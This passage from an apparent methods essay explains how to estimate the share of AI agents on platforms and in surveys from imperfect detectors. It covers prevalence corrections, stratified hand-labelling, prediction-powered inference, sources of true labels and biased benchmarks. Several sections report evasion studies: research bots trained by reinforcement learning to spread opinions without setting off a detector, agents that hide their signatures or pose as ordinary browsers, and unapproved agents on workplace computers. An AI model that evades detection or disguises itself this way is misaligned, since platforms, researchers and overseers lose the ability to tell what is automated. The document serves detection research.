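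The detector from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. On a platform where 10% of accounts are agents, its precision is 77%, and 1.1% of unflagged accounts are agents. Applying these two percentages to the example platform's 387 flagged and 9,613 unflagged accounts gives an estimate of 407 agents, when there are actually 100. Using the sensitivity and specificity from the 10% platform instead would have given the correct count.

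Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated this mistake with classifiers that output a score. They measured how often items with each score were positive in a dataset with 20% positives, then applied those rates to a dataset with 60%. The estimate was 52.6% with a strong classifier and 23.9% with a weak one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar test on data with about 51% positives. Learning the rates from a set with 30% positives made the estimate 14 points too low, and learning them from a set with 70% made it 14 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen estimates were off by less than one point on average. But the score-based method was more precise when the two sets had the same share of positives.

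### The stratified estimator

Suppose the researcher can label 1,000 accounts on the example platform. The researcher labels 200 accounts drawn at random from the flagged group and 800 drawn at random from the unflagged group.

| | Accounts | Labeled | Agents found | Share | Estimated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 387 | 200 | 47 | 23.5% | 91 |
| Not flagged | 9,613 | 800 | 1 | 0.125% | 12 |
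| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 48 | | 103 |

This is a stratified estimator: it estimates the number of agents separately in each group (or stratum) and adds the results. If a group has N accounts, of which the researcher labels n and finds a share p to be agents, the variance of its estimated count is

N²·(1 − n/N)·p(1 − p)/n

The factor 1 − n/N is there because the labeled accounts no longer contribute uncertainty. The standard errors are 8 agents for the flagged group and 11.5 for the unflagged group, which combine to 14 for the total. The estimated share is 1.03%, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The Rogan-Gladen correction had a standard error of 0.65 points when its error rates were estimated from 200 verified agents and 1,000 verified humans.

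Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one agent found in the unflagged group. Each labeled account there stands for 12 accounts, so the estimate would have been 91 if labeling had found no agents in that group and 115 if it had found two. The detector actually missed ten agents on this platform. A random draw of 800 unflagged accounts contains none of the ten about 42% of the time and exactly one about 38% of the time.

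This variance formula, like the one for the Rogan-Gladen estimate, works badly with such small numbers. If the hand check finds one missed agent, an exact 95% interval for the total number missed runs from 1 to about 64. If it finds none, there could still plausibly be 34.

Because the researcher deliberately labeled a larger share of the flagged accounts, the raw labels also give misleading error rates for the detector. It had flagged 47 of the 48 agents found, an apparent sensitivity of 98%, and 153 of the 952 humans, an apparent specificity of 84%. With these values, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an agent share of −15%. Wu and Resnick warn against estimating error rates directly from such a sample. Each label first needs a weight equal to the number of accounts it represents, about 1.9 for flagged accounts and 12 for unflagged ones. The weighted estimates of sensitivity and specificity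 are 88% and 97%, close to the true 90% and 97%.

### How to divide the labels

A random sample of 1,000 accounts from the whole platform would contain about 39 flagged accounts and 10 agents, and the estimated total number of agents on the platform would have a standard error of 30. Labeling 200 flagged and 800 unflagged accounts instead gives an expected standard error of 13.

The best split allocates labels to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For yes-or-no labels, this product is the square root of the number of agents times the number of humans in the group. It is √(90 × 297), or 163, for the flagged accounts and √(10 × 9,603), or 310, for the others. About 35% of the labels should therefore go to flagged accounts, which lowers the standard error to 12. The improvement is small,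 so the exact split matters little as long as both groups get a substantial number of labels.

The best split of hand labels between flagged and unflagged accounts doesn't depend on how common agents are. Changing the prevalence multiplies both products by the same factor, so the ratio of flagged to unflagged labels stays at √[Se(1 − Sp) / ((1 − Se)Sp)], which depends only on the detector's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Fewer missed agents would shift labels toward the flagged group, and fewer false positives would shift them away. The rule assumes that both kinds of account cost the same to label.

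Dividing the accounts into more than two groups can help if the detector gives scores. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that stratifying helps most when the detector's average error differs between groups, and that researchers can form the groups from the detector's output. Suppose 613 of the unflagged accounts scored just below the cutoff, and eight of the ten missed agents were among them. Labeling all 387 flagged accounts, about 210 of those 613 and about 400 of the other unflagged accounts would reduce the standard error from 12 to under 8.

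Nobody knows where the missed agents are before labeling, so it makes sense to label a small first batch and use the results to choose which cases to label next. The second batch depends on the first, which complicates the usual variance formulas. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) develops estimates for labels collected in several such waves.

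### Prediction-powered inference

Many detectors and language models now produce labels for large datasets, and machine-learning researchers have developed a general method for correcting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average the detector's output over all the data and then add the average error found in a random labeled subsample. Writing Ŷ for the detector's label (1 for agent, 0 for human) and Y for the reference label, the estimate is

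π̂ = average of Ŷ over all N accounts + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the n labeled accounts

On the example platform, the detector flags 3.87% of accounts. A typical random sample of 1,000 accounts would contain 30 people whom the detector flagged and one agent that it missed. The average error is therefore (1 − 30)/1,000, or −2.9 percentage points, and adding it to 3.87% gives a corrected share of 0.97%.

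The estimate is unbiased however bad the detector is, because the subsample directly measures the detector's average error. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since 1976 under the name "difference estimator". Mozer says the newer literature has not fully acknowledged this, although Angelopoulos and colleagues do mention it. Their main addition was to extend the method to many other quantities and to treat the predictions as coming from a black box.

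Prediction-powered inference is unbiased, but it can be less precise than ignoring the detector and using only the hand labels. In the random sample above, the labels alone give an unbiased estimate of 1% (10 agents in 1,000). Prediction-powered inference replaces the chance variation in the number of agents with the chance variation in the detector's errors, so it helps only if errors are, roughly, rarer than agents. The sample contains 31 errors and 10 agents, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a small labeled fraction, which is that the variance of the detector's output must be less than twice its covariance with the true label. This detector meets that condition when agents exceed about 3.3% of accounts.

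*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by multiplying the detector's output by a weight, λ, before the correction. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the labels alone. The best weight here is 0.23, the share of agents among flagged accounts minus the share among unflagged ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that, for yes-or-no labels, the best-tuned version is equivalent in large samples to an estimator that uses these two shares. That estimator is close to the stratified one, but it uses a random sample of the whole platform.

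The following table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, for 1,000 labels on a platform of 10,000 accounts with the same detector.

| Use of the 1,000 labels | 1% agents | 5% agents | 50% agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, labels alone | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
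| Random sample, best-tuned PPI++ | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Stratified sample, best split | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

When half the accounts are agents, any of the corrections is much better than the labels alone. When agents are rare, the detector is far more useful for choosing which accounts to label than for correcting a random sample afterward. If 1% of accounts are agents, a random sample without the detector would need about 4,000 labels to match the stratified result.

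Chen and colleagues prove that the original prediction-powered method always has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen if both use the same random subsample. They also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots. Two AI models predicted the votes, and a random tenth of the true votes served as labels. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The comparison doesn't include an interval calculated from the labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels, the ordinary formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so these weak predictions seem not to have helped.

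That outcome can occur even though *PPI++* states that its intervals always improve on those from labels alone, because the guarantee is for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that estimating λ from the data adds error, which the predictions must be good enough to offset. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues report that the correlation between predictions and true values must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.14 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 1,000. Before labeling starts, researchers can use the formulas and R package from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to estimate how many labels they need.

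### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar method for social scientists who label documents with language models. The method allows some units to have a higher chance of being labeled by hand than others, and it can combine the detector's output with other information, such as an account's age.

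The researcher first chooses accounts for labeling, giving each account i a known probability sᵢ above zero. The next step is to divide all the accounts at random into several parts, five in the experiments. For each part, a model learns from the labeled accounts in the other parts to predict whether an account is an agent. Every account then gets a corrected value,

Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/sᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the model's prediction and Rᵢ is 1 for labeled accounts and 0 for the rest. The average of Ỹ estimates the share of agents, and Ỹ can also replace the true label as the outcome in a regression.

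In the stratified example, a simple model would predict 0.235 for flagged accounts and 0.00125 for unflagged ones. Unlabeled accounts keep those values. The one missed agent that the researcher found had a labeling probability of 800/9,613, so its corrected value is 12, which accounts for the missed agents that nobody labeled. The corrected values make no sense as labels for individual accounts, but they average 1.03%, the same as before.

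Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 classification tasks with about 500 texts each, using 100 reference labels. On a misinformation task, a language model was right 78% of the time, but its uncorrected estimate of prevalence was off by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in fewer than 1% of runs. The corrected intervals contained it in 96% of runs. The typical error after correction was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the reference labels alone. Matching that improvement without the model would take about 35 more labels. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points after correction and 5.0 with the reference labels alone.

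### Agent status in a regression

A researcher may want to know which accounts are likely to be agents, or how agents differ from people. To answer the first question, the researcher can run a regression with agent status as the outcome. Prediction-powered inference can correct the coefficients for the detector's errors because a regression coefficient, like a mean, solves an equation involving an average over the data. The method computes that average with the detector's labels, uses the hand-labeled subsample to measure how much the detector's errors shift it, removes the shift and solves the equation.

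Comparing two groups is the simplest such regression, and it needs a separate correction for each group. In the earlier example, two groups with 1% agents each had flagged shares of 3.87% and 6.84% because their false-positive rates differed. If the groups are equally large, subtracting the average error from both leaves −0.5% and 2.5%, so the false difference of 3 points remains. Mozer shows that correcting each group with its own labeled accounts removes this bias, but adding more labels to a single overall correction cannot.

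In the second case, agent status is an explanatory variable. Suppose agents' posts get two replies on average and people's posts get five. Most flagged accounts on the example platform belong to people. If the detector's errors are unrelated to reply counts, flagged accounts therefore average 4.3 replies per post and unflagged ones 5.0, a difference of 0.7 instead of the true 3. Design-based supervised learning originally covered only outcomes, but *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends the approach to explanatory variables and to labeled samples drawn with unequal probabilities.

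It requires three regressions. One uses the detector's labels for the whole platform, and the other two use only the labeled accounts, first with the reference labels and then with the detector's. The difference between the two detector-based results shows how the labeled sample happens to differ from the platform. The method adds a tuned fraction of this difference to the result from the reference labels. To get confidence intervals, it repeats the calculation on data resampled within each stratum. (For a study of interactions, the units to sample and label would be pairs of accounts.)

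### Conditions on the labels

These methods make few assumptions about the detector, but they depend heavily on how the researcher chooses and labels the subsample. The researcher must know each account's probability of being selected for labeling, and that probability must be above zero. A sample of accounts that users reported to moderators does not meet these conditions. The common practice of checking only flagged accounts does not meet them either. On the example platform, it would have found about 91 agents and given no information about the ones the detector missed.

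The detector must also be independent of the labels used to correct its counts. If the researcher trains it on the same accounts, its errors on them will be unusually small and the correction will be too weak. Song and colleagues showed this with house-price data, where reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve the problem by training several versions of the model, each on part of the labeled data, and measuring each version's errors only on the part left out of its training. They found that this gives more precise results than setting aside some labels for training.

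The reference labels must be correct. When agents are rare, even a small labeling error can outweigh the benefit of the subsample. If reviewers mistake one human in 200 for an agent, they will find about four false agents among the 800 unflagged accounts. Each counts as 12 agents in the estimate, so the estimate rises by about 48, nearly half the true total.

Dropping hard cases causes a similar problem. In their housing data, Song and colleagues found that every method, including analysis of the labels alone, was biased when the chance of a missing label depended on the true value. Reviewers are more likely to be undecided about an agent that imitates people well than about an ordinary user, so leaving out undecided accounts would probably make the count too low. If reviewers could not decide on 20 of the 800 unflagged accounts, treating all 20 as humans would give the original estimate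 of 103 agents, while treating them all as agents would give 343.

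## Where do true labels of AI agents come from?

Every correction described so far depends on accounts whose true status the researcher knows. Researchers can create such cases themselves, by running an agent or watching a person fill in a survey. These labels are almost certainly right, but the cases may not resemble those in the field. Alternatively, someone can examine existing accounts from the field and judge what they are, but these judgments may be wrong, especially about agents that imitate people well.

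Known agents measure only a detector's sensitivity, and known humans measure only its specificity, so most studies need at least two sources of labels.

| Source of labels | What it can measure | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that researchers run | Sensitivity | Agents with other software, models or instructions |
| Humans verified in person | Specificity | People who refuse or can't take part |
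| Data from before modern language models | Specificity | New users, and people's current habits |
| Self-disclosure | Sensitivity | Agents that don't identify themselves |
| Cryptographic signatures | Sensitivity | Agents whose operators don't sign requests |
| Platform records | Both, in part | Accounts the platform itself can't classify |
| Unique tokens | Sensitivity | AI systems that never repeat the tokens |
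| Human annotators | Both | Accounts the annotators can't decide on |

### Agents that researchers run

Researchers can get positive labels cheaply by running agents themselves. They send an agent to a site or survey, note which sessions belong to it and count how many the detector flags. Vendors report near-perfect results from such tests. CloudResearch, a survey company, reports detecting all of more than 500 agent responses, and Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports catching all five agents tested.

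Those results apply to agents like the ones tested. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, also from a vendor, acknowledges that it used off-the-shelf agents in their default settings and did not measure how often the detectors flagged people. Agents in the field may also be less capable than the researchers' own. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), survey responses flagged as possible AI in one study were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the researchers' test agents did far better. The flagged responses may have come from weaker agents or from careless people, and a test on strong agents cannot show which.

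Test cases also lose their value once developers use them to improve the detector. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) present a program that searches Windows computers for AI agents an employer hasn't approved. They tested it on 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads. The first version wrongly flagged one of the workloads. The next version missed all four agents whose AI provider shares its network addresses with other companies. After they fixed both problems, the program detected all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the workloads.

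Canale and Soulis point out that these five cases "are no longer held-out tests". The cases show that the fixes worked, but not how the program would perform on new cases. Excluding these five, the program detected all eight agents and flagged none of the eight workloads. The exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 63%, and the one for its false-positive rate extends up to 37%.

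### Known humans

To be sure that a person produced a survey response, a researcher has to observe that session, in a laboratory or on video. Checking identity documents when someone joins a panel shows that the account belongs to a person, but that person could still use an agent to answer a later survey.

Observing respondents can also show that suspected agents are human. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* describes how the company paid suspicious respondents to complete a survey during a live video call. The company found rooms with 10 to 20 computers where people worked together to get through the screening questions. These "click farms" produce bad data, but a study that treated suspicious responses as known agents would have mislabeled their human workers.

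Specificity estimated from verified humans is probably too high. People who hide their location, use unusual browsers or rely on assistive software are more likely to trigger a detector, and some of them are less likely to agree to a video call.

Data from before modern language models provide many known negatives. Elazar and Antoniak used such data to measure false positives on computer science papers. But people's writing, browsers and devices have changed since then. Old account data also include scripted bots, so these data can show that a modern AI agent didn't run an account, but not that a human did.

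### Agents that identify themselves

Some agents identify themselves. Coding agents such as Claude Code can add a line to a GitHub commit (a saved set of code changes) naming the agent as a co-author. Web agents can give their name in the User-Agent header, a short text that browsers and other programs send with each request. These labels come from real-world use and take almost no effort to collect.

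They cannot identify humans, however, because a commit without a signature may come from an agent whose user switched the signature off. If the detector itself looks for the signature, it will find every agent in the reference set and appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. Researchers should remove the signature before testing. Even then, they will learn the sensitivity only for agents that disclose themselves, which may also be easier to detect in other ways. (A signature also doesn't reveal how closely a person directed the work.)

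Anyone can type another program's name into a User-Agent header. Cryptographic identification prevents such impersonation. The agent's operator signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published. A valid signature proves which operator sent the request, but you can learn little from a missing one, because ordinary visitors and most bots don't sign their requests.

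Platforms hold records that might identify both agents and people, such as payment details, login locations and the programs that post on an account's behalf. Outside researchers often see only the platform's decisions, such as suspensions, which aren't independent evidence. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, a 2022 survey, quotes a study that checked the 15 most prominent bots its detector had found. Thirteen had since been deleted, suspended or quarantined, and the study suggested that the two still active might be errors. But Twitter could have suspended a person or overlooked a bot, particularly if its own detector relied on similar signals.

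### Unique tokens

A website can sometimes find out which AI system has used its pages. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visitor different invented details, called canary tokens. One visitor might read that Alice was from New York, and another that she was from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot said Alice was from Los Angeles, it had probably received that information through the second visitor.

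The method can produce a false match if a chatbot makes up a detail that happens to be one of the tokens, or finds it on a page about someone with a similar name. Seiden and colleagues therefore required at least two matching tokens, and estimated the probability of two coincidental matches for a particular visitor at about one in a million. Each site had about 592 distinct visitors, so the probability that two invented details match some visitor's tokens is closer to one in 1,700. The researchers also discarded numbers and any token that was part of a longer one, such as "Port" in "West Port".

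The opposite error occurs when a chatbot receives the page but doesn't repeat a token, perhaps because its software cut the text short. Asking each chatbot a follow-up question reduced this risk. Four of the 22 chatbots still returned no tokens, so the study has no labels for the programs that fetch pages for those four.

Of the other 18 chatbots, six returned content that had gone to visitors with ordinary browser names such as Chrome or Safari, so a detector that looks only for declared AI names would have missed those visits. However, a token shows only that a page's content reached an AI system, not that an agent visited. Ten of the 18, for example, repeated content that a search engine's crawler had collected.

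Tokens can also reveal agents on social platforms. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that a tracked link revealed more than 1,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and calls this a lower bound.

### Human annotators

Human reviewers can label any account, including those in a random sample from the study's own platform. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) had reviewers label 3,000 Twitter accounts as human, bot or undecided. The reviewers saw examples of both kinds but received no precise instructions, and spent about 35 seconds on each account. Pairs of reviewers agreed only 75% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. Varol and colleagues nevertheless described this level of agreement as grounds for high confidence.

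They also dropped the undecided accounts. The dataset that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser later obtained had labels for 2,573 of the 3,000 accounts reviewed. If most of the other 427 were undecided, the test excluded many of the hardest cases.

Reviewers now face more convincing imitations of people. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and had to pick the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models instructed to adopt a human personality fooled the judges more than half the time. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news articles by language models from those by people. These results suggest that reviewers shouldn't rely on the text alone. They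 don't prove that account labels are worthless, because reviewers can also check an account's history and posting times.

Simple behavioral rules are not a safe substitute for true labels. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a study that assumed respondents who failed attention checks were bots, but people fail such checks at similar rates.

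User reports are another form of human judgment. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a five-day experiment on a social platform built for research. Recruited participants held 225 of the accounts, and the other 80 were bots. The bots took actions chosen by a model trained by trial and error to spread opinions without setting off an automatic detector. Each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected of being bots.

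| Reports received | Accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 17% |
| One | 30 | 47% |
| Two | 19 | 63% |
| Four | 7 | 86% |

Accounts with more reports were generally more likely to be bots, but precision peaked when the researchers required at least three reports. The larger problem was that 38 bots were among the 228 accounts nobody reported. A researcher who used reported accounts as reference labels would have seen only 42 of the 80 bots, and learned nothing about the kind that people don't notice.

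The accuracy of labels also depends on who the annotators are. Native English speakers scored 0.52 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, while other participants scored 0.15. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that the native speakers may have known more about the American political topics the bots discussed. Participants didn't improve over the five days, but nobody told them which of their reports were correct.

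### When 5% of the "human" labels are wrong

Suppose a researcher measures a detector's specificity on 1,000 supposedly verified humans, 50 of whom are really agents. As in the earlier examples, the detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. It wrongly flags about 28 of the 950 humans and correctly flags 45 of the 50 agents. The researcher counts all of these flags as false positives and calculates a false-positive rate of 7.35% instead of 3%.

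The following table shows the effect on the Rogan-Gladen correction.

| True share of agents | Flagged share | Corrected share, all labels right | Corrected share, 5% of "humans" are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.87% | 1% | −4.2% |
| 5% | 7.35% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 50% | 47.4% |

If c is the share of agents among the "human" reference labels, the corrected share comes out as

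(π − c) / (1 − c)

The correction treats the reference group as if it had no agents, so it counts only agents above that group's share. If agents make up 5% of both groups, the corrected count is zero. The formula doesn't include the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so a better detector would give the same wrong answer.

When agents are rare, errors in the agent labels do much less harm than errors in the human labels. If 5% of the "agents" in the reference set are really people, the corrected share is π/0.95, where π is the true share, so a true 1% becomes 1.05%. A limited labeling budget should therefore go first to checking the human labels.

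These calculations assume that the mislabeled agents are as easy to detect as the others. If the detector instead missed all 50, the measured false-positive rate would be 2.85%, and the corrected share for the 1% platform would be about 1.2%. That is much closer to 1%, but the researcher would also have left hard-to-detect agents out of the sensitivity test, making the detector seem more sensitive than it is.

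### Spectrum bias

Correct labels can still give the wrong error rates if the test cases are too easy. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test that easily distinguishes severely ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse among people with mild symptoms, whom doctors need to test.

Varol and colleagues' detector shows the same effect. They first trained and tested it on bots that other researchers had caught years earlier with honeypots, accounts set up to attract bots. The detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random bot higher than a random human, was 0.95 on this older data and 0.85 on the newer accounts that their reviewers had labeled. In a later model trained on both sets, scores clustered around 0.9 for the old bots, 0.6 for the newer bots, and 0.1 for the humans in both sets. The newer bots looked more like people, so a cutoff that caught nearly all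 the old bots would have missed many of the newer ones.

Timing can also make an agent easier to detect. Canale and Soulis scanned their test computer seconds after each agent started, when evidence of its connection was fresh. One agent, which connected to its AI provider only intermittently, counted as detected in the main test because the program caught it in three of five runs. When they scanned at random moments, the program caught it in only 15 of 40 scans.

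Humans can be easy cases too. In the experiment with adaptive bots, participants wrongly reported 35 of the 225 human accounts, a false-positive rate of 16%. But only 86 of the participants actively used the platform, and an inactive account gives others little reason for suspicion. La Gatta and colleagues' published accuracy scores imply that about 31 of those 86 were reported, or 36%, so the 16% rate would be far too low for a study of active accounts.

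Easy humans distort the corrected share most when agents are rare. If they made the specificity in the running example appear to be 99.5% instead of 97%, the corrected share would be 3.8% instead of 1%.

Unusually hard cases cause the opposite bias. Three of Canale and Soulis's nine ordinary workloads were "behavioral twins", programs that acted exactly like the test agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. A simple rule based on behavior flagged all three twins and one other workload, giving it an apparent specificity of 56%. The twins show why the rule fails, but the 56% depends mostly on how many twins the test included.

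### How many Twitter accounts were bots?

Varol and colleagues applied their detector, later called Botometer, to about 14 million active English-language Twitter accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% were bots. They trained several models on different mixtures of simple and sophisticated bots and chose a cutoff for each, so the range shows how much the estimate depended on the labeled set and is not a confidence interval. In an earlier test, weighted to represent all 14 million accounts, the detector's labels matched the reviewers' on 86% of accounts. The 14% of accounts where the labels differed was about as large as the estimated share of bots.

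Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested how the choice of cutoff and labeled accounts affected such results. They assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots and drew simulated populations with that share of bots from their labeled accounts. They used a cutoff of 0.76, as a German study had; a Pew Research Center study had used 0.43. The table gives the approximate results at 0.76, with the last three columns calculated from their published precision and sensitivity.

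| Labeled accounts | Precision | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged share | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets | 59% | 20% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.18 |
| German politicians and mostly English-language bots | 24% | 10% | 5.6% | 6% | 0.04 |

With either set, the flagged share was well under half the true 15%. The two rows have similar totals, but three-quarters of the accounts flagged in the second belonged to people. With a J of only 0.04, the second total would also be nearly hopeless to correct.

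The test results depended heavily on which humans were included. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined the same 928 bots with two different groups of politicians, the AUC was 0.93 with members of the US Congress and 0.77 with members of the German parliament.

Botometer's creators replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated, which would make the reference labels wrong. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whose scores exceeded the cutoff and found only one with any sign of automation, a link that copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. This largely answers the objection, although the politicians don't represent ordinary users well. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser chose them, along with accounts openly identified as bots, because the cases were clear-cut, and they expected Botometer to do worse on real Twitter data.

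### Blind trials

A blind trial measures both error rates under the same conditions, without telling the detector's developers which cases are which. In 2026 CloudResearch announced one for survey detectors, called the Bot Olympics, with a $50,000 prize and researchers at MIT as judges. Paris (2026), in *The Bot Olympics*, sets out the design:

1. Entrants submit AI agents, and vendors submit detectors.
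2. The organizers collect responses from 500 verified humans and 500 runs of each agent, using surveys of several types and lengths.
3. The MIT judges give every response a random identifier and keep the key.
4. The detectors classify the responses, and the judges publish the share of agents caught and the share of humans wrongly flagged.

This design improves on a vendor's own test because it measures false positives, an outside group does the scoring, and the entrants have an incentive to build agents that are hard to detect. CloudResearch plans a new round every three months. Each round will need new agents, because the old ones are no longer a fair test once developers have adjusted their detectors to them.

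The number of different agents tested equals the number of entries, no matter how many times each agent runs. If a detector flags none of the 500 humans, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, in a survey where 1% of respondents were agents, about four in ten flags would be false even if the detector caught every agent. The humans also come from CloudResearch's own vetted panel, and the camera check is optional. Specificity could be lower on panels with more click-farm workers or people using unusual devices.

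CloudResearch, which sells the detectors that entrants must beat, argues that if nobody wins the prize, that will be strong evidence that undetectable survey agents don't yet exist. This claim seems too strong, because someone who makes money from such an agent has good reason not to enter it. In mid-2026 the company said it expected the first results within weeks, but none appear to have been published by early December.

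Researchers could use the same design on a smaller scale. With the platform's permission, they could add known agents and observed humans to each new survey and hide their identities from whoever runs the detector. The error rates would then come from the same questionnaire and weeks as the count they are meant to correct.

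## What if the field data differ from the data the detector was tested on?

A researcher without reference labels from the platform being studied has to test the detector on a benchmark, a set of accounts from elsewhere that are known to be run by agents or by people. Agents usually make up a different share of the benchmark than of the platform, and the agents and people in the benchmark may also behave differently from those on the platform. Each correction method can handle only some of these differences.

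Quantification learning, which estimates class shares, grew out of this problem. The computer scientist George Forman named the task in 2005. In one of his tests, a classifier scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, but its counts became badly wrong as he varied the share of positives. In *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008), Forman gives the example of tracking flu cases from month to month, where the share of positives is expected to change.

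The Rogan-Gladen formula, the field's "adjusted classify and count", uses only the detector's yes-or-no labels, but other methods use the full score.

### A detector with three scores

Suppose a detector gives each account a low, middle or high score. A researcher tests it on a benchmark that is half agents and half people, then runs it on a platform with 10,000 accounts, of which 4% are agents.

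| Score | Share of agents with this score | Share of humans with this score | Accounts on the platform | Chance of being an agent, benchmark | Chance of being an agent, platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 7,720 | 11% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 20% | 17% | 1,712 | 54% | 4.7% |
| High | 70% | 3% | 568 | 96% | 49% |

A detector is calibrated on a dataset if, for example, 96% of the accounts it gives a 96% chance of being agents are agents. If the probabilities are calibrated on the benchmark, averaging them over the platform gives an agent share of 23%, almost six times the true share. Even on a platform with no agents, the average would be 21%.

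The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct share, 4%, at either cutoff. If the detector flags only high scores, it flags 5.68% of accounts, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. If it also flags middle scores, it flags 22.8%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Even if the error rates are known exactly, the standard error of the corrected share is 0.35 percentage points with the higher cutoff and 0.60 with the lower one. Forman's "median sweep" avoids choosing a single cutoff by making the correction at many cutoffs and taking the median result.

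### Expectation-maximization

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker adjust each account's probability of being an agent. The researcher guesses the share of agents, recalculates every account's probability using that guess, and averages the results to get a better guess. The researcher then repeats the last two steps, a method called expectation-maximization.

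The recalculation uses odds, the probability that an account is an agent divided by the probability that it is not. If π is the guessed share and π₀ is the share in the benchmark, then

new odds = benchmark odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

In the benchmark, an account with a high score has odds of 0.70/0.03, or about 23 to 1. With a guess of 10%, the odds fall to 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. The probability falls to 12% for a middle score and 1.4% for a low score. Averaging over the platform's 10,000 accounts gives

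0.0568 × 72% + 0.1712 × 12% + 0.772 × 1.4% ≈ 7.1%

The next two rounds give 5.8% and 5.1%. After about a dozen rounds the estimate reaches 4.0% and stops changing, because the recalculated probabilities also average 4%. This is the share that makes the platform's scores most likely. Starting from a guess of 50% leads to the same estimate, and the first round gives the 23% found earlier. Averaging the benchmark's probabilities is therefore the same as stopping this method after that first round.

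Expectation-maximization has a standard error of 0.34 points here, only slightly smaller than that of the Rogan-Gladen formula with the higher cutoff, because nearly all the useful information is in the high scores. Expectation-maximization would help more with a detector whose middle scores also separated agents from people.

### Distribution matching and mixture estimates

Another approach, called distribution matching, is to calculate what the platform's scores would look like for different shares of agents and choose the share that best fits the actual scores.

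| Assumed share of agents | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | Total difference from the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% | 5.6 points |
| 2% | 78.6% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 2.8 points |
| 4% | 77.2% | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0 points |
| 10% | 73.0% | 17.3% | 9.7% | 8.4 points |

Real samples never match exactly, so the researcher has to choose how to measure the difference. Versions of the method also differ in how many bins they divide the scores into.

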